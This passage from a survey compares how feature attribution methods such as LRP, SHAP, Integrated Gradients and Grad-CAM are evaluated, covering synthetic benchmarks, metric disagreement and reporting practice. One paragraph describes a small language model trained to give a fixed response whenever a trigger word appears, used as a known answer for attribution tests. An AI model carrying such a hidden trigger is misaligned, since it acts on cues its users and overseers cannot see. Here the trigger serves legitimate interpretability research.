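A second test asks whether explanations depend on the class. The researchers explained two wrong species, each of which shared two different parts with the bird in the image. The explanation of each species should favour the parts that belong to it, and guessing would get this right half the time. The results for an image transformer were:

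| Method | Rank correlation with the effect of removing each part | Correct parts for each species |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.58 | 75% |
| LRP variant for transformers | 0.48 | 95% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 48% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 91% |
| Gradient × input | 0.02 | 67% |

The LRP variant, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, combines LRP with gradients of the attention weights. Its success shows that a method based on LRP can distinguish classes well, but not that every form of LRP can. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of method and network, none of which included SHAP.

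Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods are good at finding the important parts but poor at ranking them. Redundancy may explain some of the low correlations. There are 2,592 possible combinations of parts and only 50 species, so a network can often recognise a bird from two or three parts. As with max(x₁, x₂), removing one part may barely change the output, even if the network relies heavily on those parts as a group. The researchers acknowledge that their answer key assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately.

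### Forcing a network to use a planted feature

Another approach is to add a marker, such as a watermark, to all the training images of one class, but this doesn't prove that the network uses the marker. If dogs always appear indoors and birds always outdoors, a network can classify them by the animal, the background or both. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) examined an earlier benchmark of this kind, whose answer key attributed the classification entirely to the background. A network trained on the benchmark's images did well with the animal alone and with the background alone, so the answer key was invalid.

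They solved this by making the original content useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels by coin flip, and then altered every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Without using the alteration, no network can be right more than half the time on average, so one that reaches 95% accuracy must be using it.

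The answer key also has to cover every place where a marker could appear. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative image by the missing watermark at the top, so an attribution score there may be correct even though that area has no watermark.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and analysed the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best of the five methods they tested, which did not include LRP, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. Spreading the scores evenly would have put 40% there, so SHAP closed about half of the gap between an even spread and a perfect result.

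The expected score of nearly 100% is somewhat too strict. For example, a network might compute 10w + x₃, where w is 1 with the watermark and −1 without it, and x₃ lies between −1 and 1. The sign of the output depends only on the watermark, so the network is always right, but x₃ still changes the output. A faithful explanation of the output should therefore give x₃ some credit. High accuracy proves that the network uses the watermark, but the network may also use other features.

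A recent benchmark on tabular data has a similar gap between the answer key and what the network uses. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated three datasets with 20 features each. Only the first five or six features determined the label, and the rest were noise. SHAP put 16% of its attribution on the noise features in the linear task, 41% in a nonlinear task and 50% in a task with interactions. Katakam's method, which filters out the less common directions in the network's gradients, put 7%, 24% and 40% on them in the same three tasks. The benchmark did not include LRP.

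These figures may overstate SHAP's errors, because the networks may really have used the noise features. Katakam added random errors to the process that set the labels, so no rule based on the informative features can predict every label. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training data in the two harder tasks, so they had memorised some of the errors, and the noise features could have helped them do so. The answer key comes from the formula behind the labels, not from the trained network, so a method that filters out noise can match the key better than a faithful explanation would. Shuffling the noise columns and checking whether the network's outputs change would show how much of SHAP's attribution was wrong.

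### Networks built by hand

If researchers choose a network's weights themselves, they know exactly what it computes. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each perform one kind of reasoning. They compare these to unit tests, which programmers use to check one piece of software at a time. In one network, some features cancel the effect of others. For example, a normal temperature might usually lower a patient's predicted risk of death, but not if the patient has just taken fever medicine.

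The table gives the average squared error compared with the key, so lower is better. Shapley sampling estimates the same values as Kernel SHAP by adding features in random orders.

| Behaviour tested | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Features that cancel others | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
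| Weights that depend on a category | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical AND | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Zero as a meaningful value | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 11.899 |

Kernel SHAP's poor results more likely come from evaluating too few groups of features than from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear network, the cause Lee and colleagues suggest. The network with cancelling features has 20 inputs and thus more than a million groups. The linear fit can't be the full explanation, since Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression gives exact Shapley values when it includes every group. When relying on Kernel SHAP, it's therefore worth checking whether the scores change with more samples.

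The last row covers features that matter greatly to a prediction even though their value is zero, such as a heart rate of zero. Gradient × input multiplies by the zero, so it gives the feature no credit. Lee and colleagues did not test LRP, but its basic rule would fail in the same way because an input of zero adds nothing to a neuron's sum. Other methods can succeed by comparing the zero with a more normal baseline.

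Another network exposed a discrepancy in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods. Some of the network's inputs add the same amount to every class score. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so these inputs don't affect the probabilities and should get no credit. Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends a normalisation step when explaining class scores, but Captum applied it to the probabilities instead. With the step in the right place, the error fell to zero. On an ordinary network, a user could not have told this software error from a real property of the network.

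Knowing every weight doesn't determine the correct scores. Suppose a feature x has a weight of 1 when a category is 0 and 3 when the category is 1. With x = 2 and the category at 1, the output is 6. One answer key might give all 6 to x, since the category only selects the weight. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give 4 to x and 2 to the category. Lee and colleagues set their answer keys by replacing inputs with baseline values, usually zero, so a method can get a nonzero error just because it defines a score differently.

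Hand-built networks can also exaggerate a method's weakness. On cancelling features, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060 when the researchers used trained networks instead. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, whereas the hand-built version switches off a single path and leaves no gradient. *AttributionLab* (2023), another fully synthetic test, also acknowledges that its settings may seem primitive compared with real data and networks.

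Lee and colleagues tried to build a known right answer into a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by training it to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the version that did this more reliably, leave-one-out put all its attribution on the trigger, compared with 67% for Shapley sampling, 14% for Kernel SHAP and 4% for Integrated Gradients. The task is ideal for leave-one-out because the response depends on a single word with no substitute. In the less reliable version, no method put more than 8% on the trigger. The methods may have failed, or the model may have relied less on the word.

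### Better overlap with a tumour

In medicine, researchers often use a doctor's outline of a tumour as the right answer. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) argue against this practice in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scans, once in the usual way and once with an extra objective. The extra objective rewarded Grad-CAM maps that moved with the image when the researchers flipped or cropped it. It didn't use the tumour outlines.

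| Measure | Ordinary training | Extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored pixel is inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of attribution inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion test, higher is better | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion test, lower is better | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions, higher is better | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Overlap with tumours clearly improved, but of the three faithfulness tests, one result improved, one worsened and one was tied. The differences in insertion and deletion were smaller than the typical variation between groups of patients, so they are weak evidence of a real change. The study used one dataset and tested only Grad-CAM, but its main point applies equally to LRP and SHAP because it concerns the answer key rather than the attribution method.

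This dataset also shows why overlap is a poor standard. Earlier work had found that a classifier can predict the tumour type without seeing the tumour, from cues such as which slice of the brain the doctors chose to include. For pituitary tumours, the networks were right about 94% of the time, but only around 5% or less of the attribution was inside the tumour. The maps may be wrong, or the networks may be using the position of the slice. If the networks are using the position, a map that covered the tumour would wrongly reassure a doctor that they were relying on the tumour. The object-box test that favoured composite LRP has the same limitation.

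### A useful feature that says nothing about the label

Researchers also disagree about what counts as the right answer. Suppose one sensor records x₁ = signal + noise, a second records only that noise, x₂, and we want to predict the signal. The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. If the signal and noise are independent and equally variable, x₁ alone has a correlation of only 0.71 with the signal, and x₂ alone carries no information about the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*.

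Wilming, Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation should call a feature important only if the feature has a statistical association with the label. By this standard, common methods are wrong to give x₂ any credit. With a signal of 2 and noise of 1, the input is (3, 1) and the output is 2. Basic LRP gives scores of (3, −1). Shapley values give the same scores with a baseline of zero, or with marginal values from data that average zero. Conditional Shapley values reduce the error but don't remove it. They are (1.75, 0.25) if the signal and noise follow normal distributions with a mean of zero.

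The α1β0 rule gives the correct answer here, (2, 0), but fails when the noise is −1. The input is then (1, −1) and the output is still 2, but both products at the neuron are positive, so the rule divides the credit equally, (1, 1).

Deletion tests favor methods that give credit to x₂. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 2 to 3 and makes the predictions less accurate, so a method that ignores x₂ will score worse. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, cite work by Wilming and colleagues showing that faithfulness tests reward credit to suppressors in this way, and conclude that the tests are unsuitable for detecting whether a model relies on a spurious shortcut.

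A faithful explanation must report x₂, because the model uses it. Clark and colleagues themselves state that the best possible model has to use suppressors. If the second sensor broke and always read zero, the predictions would get worse, and an explanation that had left out x₂ would have given no warning. However, it is a mistake to read the score as a fact about the label. A scientist who took x₂ for a cause of the signal, or an engineer who removed it as a shortcut, would be misled even if the score was accurate.

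Clark and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts reoffending and uses race or sex only as suppressors, to remove their influence on other features. An auditor who saw a high score for race might demand that it be removed, which could make the model less fair. The auditor can't distinguish this case from discrimination using attribution scores alone. Testing whether each feature is associated with the label on its own helps separate suppressors from informative features, and it doesn't require changing the explanation.

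### Does a highlighted watermark reveal a shortcut?

One of LRP's best-known successes is exposing a horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues saw the tag in LRP heatmaps, then found that it appeared mostly on images of horses. Many researchers have taken this as evidence that attribution methods can reveal what a network has learned.

Clark and colleagues tested this interpretation in February 2026 with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of the data:

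- *Informative:* a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- *Balanced:* it appeared on half of each, so it said nothing about the animal.
- *Absent:* no training image had a watermark.

The networks trained on informative watermarks learned the shortcut. They scored a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat 92% of the time on similar data, but 79% of the time when the watermarks in the test images were balanced. Networks trained on balanced watermarks did so about 89% of the time on all three kinds of test data.

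If attribution reflects what a network has learned, the first group should give the watermark far more credit than the second. Clark and colleagues compared the average attribution per pixel in the watermarked area with the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 2 for images with a watermark and about 1 for images without one, however they had trained the network. The table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explains:

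| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Watermark informative rather than balanced in training |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε rule | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ rule | 54% | 3% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Edge detector, no network | 39% | 0% |

The highest attribution to watermarks came from the networks that had never seen one in training.

Reversing the colour code, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels had low ones, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. But the ε rule and Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less attribution than before the watermark was added. The ε rule probably did this because it is closely related to gradient × input, which gives large scores to large pixel values and zero to a pixel value of zero. The αβ rule still tended to highlight the watermark, apparently because it responds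 more to edges.

Clark and colleagues conclude that visually striking features drive attribution largely independently of the model. The result with reversed colours is good evidence that the scores depend on an arbitrary choice in how the image is stored. The other results are less conclusive because a network can respond to a watermark without having learned a shortcut. It may subtract the watermark to classify the animal underneath, or the unfamiliar pattern may interfere with its classification. The networks trained without watermarks performed slightly worse when some of the test images had them, falling from about 90% to 87% on balanced data. A faithful method should therefore give the watermark some credit in all three groups.

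The researchers also discarded the signs of the scores, which hides whether the watermark counts towards "dog" or "cat". In a network that has learned the shortcut, it should count consistently towards "dog", while in a balanced network it should not consistently favour either class. A fairer test would add the watermark to each photograph, measure how far the output moves towards "dog" or "cat", and compare that change with the signed attribution in the watermarked area. The study used only one type of network and default settings, so it doesn't show how well composite LRP would perform.

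Even with these reservations, the horse example is weaker evidence for LRP than it first appears. The heatmap pointed to a real shortcut, but in Clark and colleagues' experiment the watermark also stood out in networks for which it was useless as a clue to the label. As Zhou and colleagues note, someone who already suspects an artefact can run the network on pairs of images with and without it and measure the effect directly. A tag that lights up in a heatmap is a good reason to run that test, but its brightness does little to predict the result.

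## Do the tests agree on which method is best?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients often produce different lists of important features for the same prediction. A faithfulness test may not settle which list to trust, because another test can rank the methods in the opposite order. Researchers have measured disagreement both between explanations and between tests.

### How often explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always run several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often find that the methods disagree. They used "disagree" to mean that the methods gave different top features, a different order of features or different signs. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods can't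 be compared.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the k features with the largest scores. Suppose one explanation of a loan decision lists income (+), debt (−), age (+) and savings (+), in that order, and another lists income (+), age (+), debt (+) and job (+). With k = 4, the results are:

| Measure | Features that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (in both lists) | income, debt, age | 0.75 |
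| Sign agreement (in both lists, same sign) | income, age | 0.50 |
| Rank agreement (in both lists, same position) | income | 0.25 |
| Signed rank agreement (same sign and position) | income | 0.25 |

The other two measures are the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

The researchers applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but not LRP. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but this measure was lenient here because it compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and two random lists would average an agreement of 0.71.

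On tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The disagreement is unsurprising, since neither gradients nor SmoothGrad multiplies by the input.

Disagreement was worse on text. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions while the other two scored single pixels, so these figures don't show that LIME and SHAP agree more closely in general.

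Many such disagreements arise because the methods answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey propose checking for this before treating a disagreement as real:

1. Make sure both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature.
2. Compare their baselines and value functions.
3. Rerun each method with more samples to see how much of the difference is estimation error.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

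*GRANITE* (2026) similarly counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they differ because of how they fill in missing features or handle interactions, and it searches for regions of the input space where the explanations agree. However, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, warns that explanations can agree closely and all be wrong.

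Explanations can also differ because they come from different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared explanations from pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same input. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% shared none of the three. Because of the Rashomon effect, both explanations in such a pair may be faithful.

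### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient × input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, another third concerned which explanation fitted their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the scores against the model.

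The paper reports that 12 of 14 respondents (86%) either relied on rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements in their own work. The other two suggested using a faithfulness metric, which helps only if the result doesn't depend on which metric they choose.

### LATEC's 17 methods and 20 metrics

The largest comparison so far is LATEC, a benchmark introduced in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024). It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points in space that represent an object). It uses three datasets and three network designs for each type of data, giving 7,560 combinations in all. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (whether explanations stay similar after small changes) and three measure complexity (whether the attribution concentrates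 on few features).

For each metric, they combined the scores across datasets and networks and ranked the methods. The table gives average ranks on the faithfulness metrics, where lower is better. The "spread" is the standard deviation of a method's ranks across the 11 metrics on images. Random ranks from 1 to 17 would have a spread of about 4.9.

| Method | Images (of 17) | Spread on images | 3D scans (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
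|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Gradient × input | 7.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 4.0 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

Three of these methods estimate Shapley values: DeepLIFT SHAP, Kernel SHAP and Expected Gradients (also called Gradient SHAP). On images, their average ranks range from the best to nearly the worst, so a claim that "SHAP" is faithful or unfaithful means little without the name of the variant. Klein and colleagues suggest that Kernel SHAP did badly on images partly because someone must divide each image into regions, and the method's performance depends strongly on how they do it.

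LRP's average combines one first place with ten ranks of 11th or lower. It came first on a metric that checks whether images with similar explanations get the same predicted class. Klein and colleagues attribute its low ranks to its tendency to credit very few pixels, which leaves out some important ones. The same tendency gave it first place on all three complexity metrics for images.

These results conflict with those of Blücher and colleagues, who found that LRP did far better than gradient × input when they deleted patches of ImageNet photographs. The choice of LRP rules may explain part of the difference. LATEC used the ε and γ rules on convolutional networks and a positive-only rule on transformers, and it didn't test AttnLRP. Its researchers chose each method's settings by visual inspection and checked how much the settings mattered for only five methods. LATEC's results are therefore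 good evidence about the LRP settings it tested, but weaker evidence about LRP with well-chosen rules.

To find out whether the metrics agreed, Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would, for each of the nine combinations of image dataset and network. The ranks from the faithfulness metrics passed this test in all nine cases for Expected Gradients and in seven for Kernel SHAP, but in only two for LRP. Averaged over all methods, they passed in 44% of cases. Failing the test doesn't prove that the ranks are random, since 11 ranks are too few to detect moderate agreement reliably. But it does mean that a researcher who used only one or two metrics could easily have placed LRP much higher or lower.

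Klein and colleagues conclude that Expected Gradients consistently ranks near the top for faithfulness and robustness. Their faithfulness results support this on images and, less strongly, on scans, where it ranked fourth. On point clouds, its average faithfulness rank of 8.0 is slightly worse than the 7.5 expected from random ranking.

The 11 faithfulness metrics also provide less independent evidence than 11 unrelated tests would. Most of them alter the image and record how the output changes, so off-distribution inputs can distort their results in the same way. If several deletion tests all favour methods that scatter their scores, averaging the test results strengthens that bias.

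### High correlations that don't preserve the ranking

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) compared metrics on eight image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, but didn't test LRP. Most metrics correlated weakly with each other, which suggests that they measure different properties. Versions of the same metric that differed only in how they replaced removed pixels correlated much more strongly on ImageNet, from 0.54 to 0.92. The researchers concluded that these versions give largely redundant information.

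That conclusion seems to contradict the finding that changing the fill can change which method wins. The two results are compatible because Gevaert and colleagues calculated correlations across images for each method separately, then averaged over methods. Suppose two methods get these scores on three images, and higher is better:

| Fill | Method A | Method B | Winner on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
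| Average colour | 1, 2, 3 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | B |
| Blur | 2, 3, 4 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | A |

For each method, the correlation between scores under the two fills is 1, but the best-scoring method differs between the fills on every image. High correlations of this kind show that the same images get high scores under both fills, but someone choosing between methods needs to know whether the methods stay in the same order.

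Gevaert and colleagues also measured how consistently each metric ranks the methods from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the ranking is the same on every image and 0 if it is no more consistent than chance. α was low for most metrics, so a method that scores better than another on average can still score worse on many images.

Which method is best can also depend on the dataset. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP (another name for DeepLIFT SHAP) beat the faster DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images for most metrics. On handwritten digits, however, DeepLIFT won on most images for almost all metrics.

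*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to newer types of network. It tested 11 methods, but not LRP or SHAP, on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, using six metrics. SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on an image transformer, and occlusion (leave-one-out with patches) on CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP's image network has the same architecture as that transformer, so the best method may depend on how a network was trained as well as on its architecture.

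Two of these wins are narrow. If we weight every dataset equally, the domain averages in their results give SmoothGrad an average rank of about 4.6 on ResNet-50, compared with 4.9 for plain gradients. On CLIP, occlusion averages about 4.4 and Grad-CAM about 4.8. Grad-CAM wins more clearly on the image transformer, with an average rank of about 3.5, compared with 5.1 for the next-best method. SmoothGrad falls from first on ResNet-50 to near the bottom on the transformer, which is stronger evidence that rankings don't transfer between models than the changes in first place alone.

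### What the toolkits standardise

Software libraries make it easier to run the same test on different methods. Three of them serve different kinds of data:

| Toolkit | Main use | What it standardises |
|---|---|---|
| Quantus (2023) | Neural networks, especially image classifiers | Code for metrics of faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and formal properties |
| OpenXAI (2022) | Tabular data | Datasets, trained models, metrics and public leaderboards |
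| EvalxNLP (2025) | Transformers that process text | Eight attribution methods, with metrics of faithfulness, plausibility and complexity |

Shared code removes one source of disagreement, since two researchers who write their own deletion tests may differ in small details without noticing. But the user must still choose the metrics and many of their settings, such as the fill value or the number of pixels removed at each step. Accepting the defaults makes results comparable, but a default suited to colour photographs may be wrong for handwritten digits. For example, blacking out a pixel does nothing if it was already black.

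### Testing the metric itself

Since nobody knows the correct attributions, we can't check a faithfulness metric by seeing whether it prefers them. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues introduced a partial substitute in 2023 with MetaQuantus, which disturbs the input or the network and records how the metric responds. It checks two things:

- *Small disturbances should make little difference.* If slight noise leaves the network's predictions unchanged, the metric should give explanations similar scores and keep the methods in a similar order.
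- *Large disturbances should make a clear difference.* If heavy noise changes the predictions, the metric's results should change too.

MetaQuantus measures both responses for the individual scores and for the ranking of methods, then averages the four results into a number between 0 and 1. Results of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, for example, would give the metric a score of 0.7. The reliability scores of 0.61 to 0.65 for the versions of the randomisation test come from this kind of check.

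A metric can pass both checks and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a metric could report how much of a heatmap's attribution lies near the centre of the image. Slight noise would barely change the result, and heavy noise might scatter the heatmap and change it sharply, so the metric could get a high score. But it would mostly measure where the subject is in the photograph. MetaQuantus can help us reject an erratic metric, but a high score doesn't show that the metric measures faithfulness.

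### Choosing the settings that make a method win

In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show how a researcher could exploit the freedom to choose a metric's settings. They used a deletion test to compare LRP, saliency and Kernel SHAP on four image datasets. The test had 18 versions, which differed in how many pixels were removed per step (three options), what replaced them (blur or one of two kinds of noise) and whether the scores were normalised. All these settings are common in published work.

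On handwritten digits, changing the fill from noise to blur moved LRP from last place to first. On a set of chest X-rays, the researchers could make any of the three methods win by choosing the settings. The scores below are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better:

| Settings on the chest X-rays | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 | LRP |
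| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 | LRP |
| Chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 | Saliency |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 | Kernel SHAP |

Saliency and Kernel SHAP differ by about 0.4, which may be within the noise for 500 images. LRP moves from first place to a clear last, which is a much larger change. A reader who saw only one row of this table would not know that another reasonable choice gives a different result.

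Their remedy, the Mean Resilience Rank, ranks the methods under every setting and averages the ranks. With M methods and a set A of settings, a method's score is

MRR = (1 / |A|) · Σ rank(a) / M

where the sum runs over the settings a in A, and the best method under each setting has rank 0. If we apply this to just the four rows above, LRP has the ranks 0, 0, 2 and 2, which gives 4 / (4 · 3), or 0.33. Saliency gets 0.42 and Kernel SHAP 0.25, so Kernel SHAP comes first even though it wins only one row. Over all 18 settings, however, LRP came first with 0.21, and Kernel SHAP had 0.33.

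Even with this remedy, someone could still influence the result by choosing the list of settings, as Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge. Fixing the list before seeing any results would help. The ranks also don't show how large the differences between methods are, and they can change when someone adds another method to the comparison.

Averaged over the four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. The gap between LRP and Kernel SHAP is too small to show which is better, given how much their ranks varied between settings. On ImageNet, saliency had the best score under the starting settings and under each of the three sets of settings chosen to favour a method. Yet LRP had the best average rank over all the settings there, so it must beat saliency under some of the others. The search for settings that favoured LRP evidently didn't find them, so it may understate how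 far someone could manipulate the result.

### Stability tests and changed predictions

Robustness metrics alter an image slightly and penalise an explanation that changes. This is wrong when the network now predicts a different class, because a faithful explanation should then change too. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, therefore compare explanations only when the predicted class stays the same. They note that Quantus is built on the assumption that the prediction stays the same but doesn't remove the cases where it changes.

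They rotated images, shifted them sideways, brightened them, added noise or compressed them as JPEG files. They used four networks and three datasets. Without the filter, up to 99% of the image pairs they compared would have had different predictions:

| Change to the image | Pairs with the same predicted class |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 34.5% |
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 30.9% |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% |
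| Higher brightness | 0.8% |
| Shift by 20 pixels | 0.1% |

The 99% figure describes an extreme case. The researchers used networks trained on ImageNet without fine-tuning them for CIFAR-10 or COCO, so many predictions on those two datasets were probably fragile from the start. The reported figures also conflict. Even if a dataset kept the highest reported share of pairs for each kind of change, it would keep only about 41% on average, but the paper reports 63.3% for ImageNet. The filter is still a sound idea, because comparing explanations of two different predictions can't show that an explanation method is unstable.

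Among the pairs that passed the filter, Grad-CAM was the most stable method. On ImageNet it scored 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.46 for Integrated Gradients, 0.43 for Gradient SHAP and 0.33 for LIME. The researchers didn't test LRP. The score is the average of structural similarity, rank correlation and the overlap of the 100 highest-scored values. The researchers rescaled the rank correlation before averaging, so unrelated maps score 0.5 on that part instead of 0. Gradient SHAP's rescaled value of 0.57 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.14.

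Rotation and shifting make the test harder to interpret. If a dog moves 20 pixels to the right, a faithful heatmap should move with it, but the test compares the two maps at the same pixel positions. This penalizes coarse Grad-CAM maps less than pixel-level maps. Moving the second map back before comparing it would distinguish real instability from correct movement.

### How to report a comparison

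No single test can establish that a method is best, but researchers can make their comparisons easier to check. The proposals in this literature for doing this can be summarized as five practices.

*State what the scores mean and how you computed them.* Sarpong and Commey's checklist, published in July 2026, has ten items:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; the baseline |
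| The method | The value function or removal scheme; the path or sampling plan; the formal properties satisfied; the number of samples, random seeds and estimation error |
| The evidence | A randomisation test; at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability; known failures that may apply |

Each item prevents a specific misunderstanding. Without knowing the value function, for example, a reader can't tell whether a SHAP score for an unused feature is an error or the expected result of conditional values. None of the checklist's ten items covers LRP's propagation rules, although Sarpong and Commey count them among the choices that define a method. LRP users should therefore also list the rule for every layer and say whether they merged the batch-normalisation layers.

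It helps to use tests with different weaknesses. Two deletion tests that fill in the removed features differently can show whether the results depend on the fill, but both still alter the input. A randomisation test or a task with a known answer adds evidence with other sources of error. Gevaert and colleagues suggest a pilot study on a few dozen images to find metrics that rank methods consistently but have low correlations with each other. Consistency matters because a metric that returned random numbers would also have a low correlation with every other metric.

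Random attributions are a useful control because most metrics have no natural scale, so a deletion score of 20 means little on its own. Gevaert and colleagues give each image one set of random attributions and test whether each method scores significantly better than these on the same images. They also suggest an edge detector as a tougher control.

A researcher can list all reasonable fills and step sizes in advance, run the test with each, and publish all the results along with the average. This takes more computation, but it lets readers see whether a method wins under every setting or only a few. The researcher should report the spread over images and random seeds separately, because a larger sample reduces that uncertainty but doesn't fix a poor choice of fill.

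The reversals between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT, and SmoothGrad's worse results on transformers, are good reasons to test methods on the model and data you will use instead of relying only on a published leaderboard. When Gevaert and colleagues applied their full procedure to ImageNet, some metrics favoured DeepSHAP and others favoured Grad-CAM. They suggest that a developer might show both explanations, or only Grad-CAM if computing time is limited.

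### Where recommendations still conflict

Researchers who have run large comparisons still give different advice:

| Source | Setting | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | Images in general | Start with Expected Gradients; avoid Kernel SHAP and LIME |
| Klein and colleagues | Image transformers | Use Chefer and colleagues' LRP variant instead of plain LRP |
| Kowsar and colleagues | Image transformers with ordinary training | Use Grad-CAM |
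| Kowsar and colleagues | CLIP on medical images | Use occlusion |
| Sarpong and Commey | Tabular data | Use TreeSHAP in interventional mode by default |
| Fresz and colleagues | Mosaics of photographs | Use LRP or Kernel SHAP |

Some of these recommendations are compatible because they concern different data. The recommendations on Kernel SHAP for images do conflict, probably because the tests differ. A method can do well on Fresz and colleagues' mosaics by scoring large regions. But most of LATEC's faithfulness metrics depend on which parts of a single image change the output, and an unsuitable division into regions can hide which parts those are.

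The evidence behind the advice on transformers is mixed. The LRP variant that Klein and colleagues recommend came first on three of their faithfulness metrics for images but 16th or 17th on three others. Its ranks had a spread of 6.0, more than random ranks would have. Klein and colleagues warn that the choice of metric matters most for attention-based methods like this one. They didn't test AttnLRP, and Kowsar and colleagues didn't test any form of LRP, so neither benchmark can be used to check the favourable results that AttnLRP's developers reported on image transformers.
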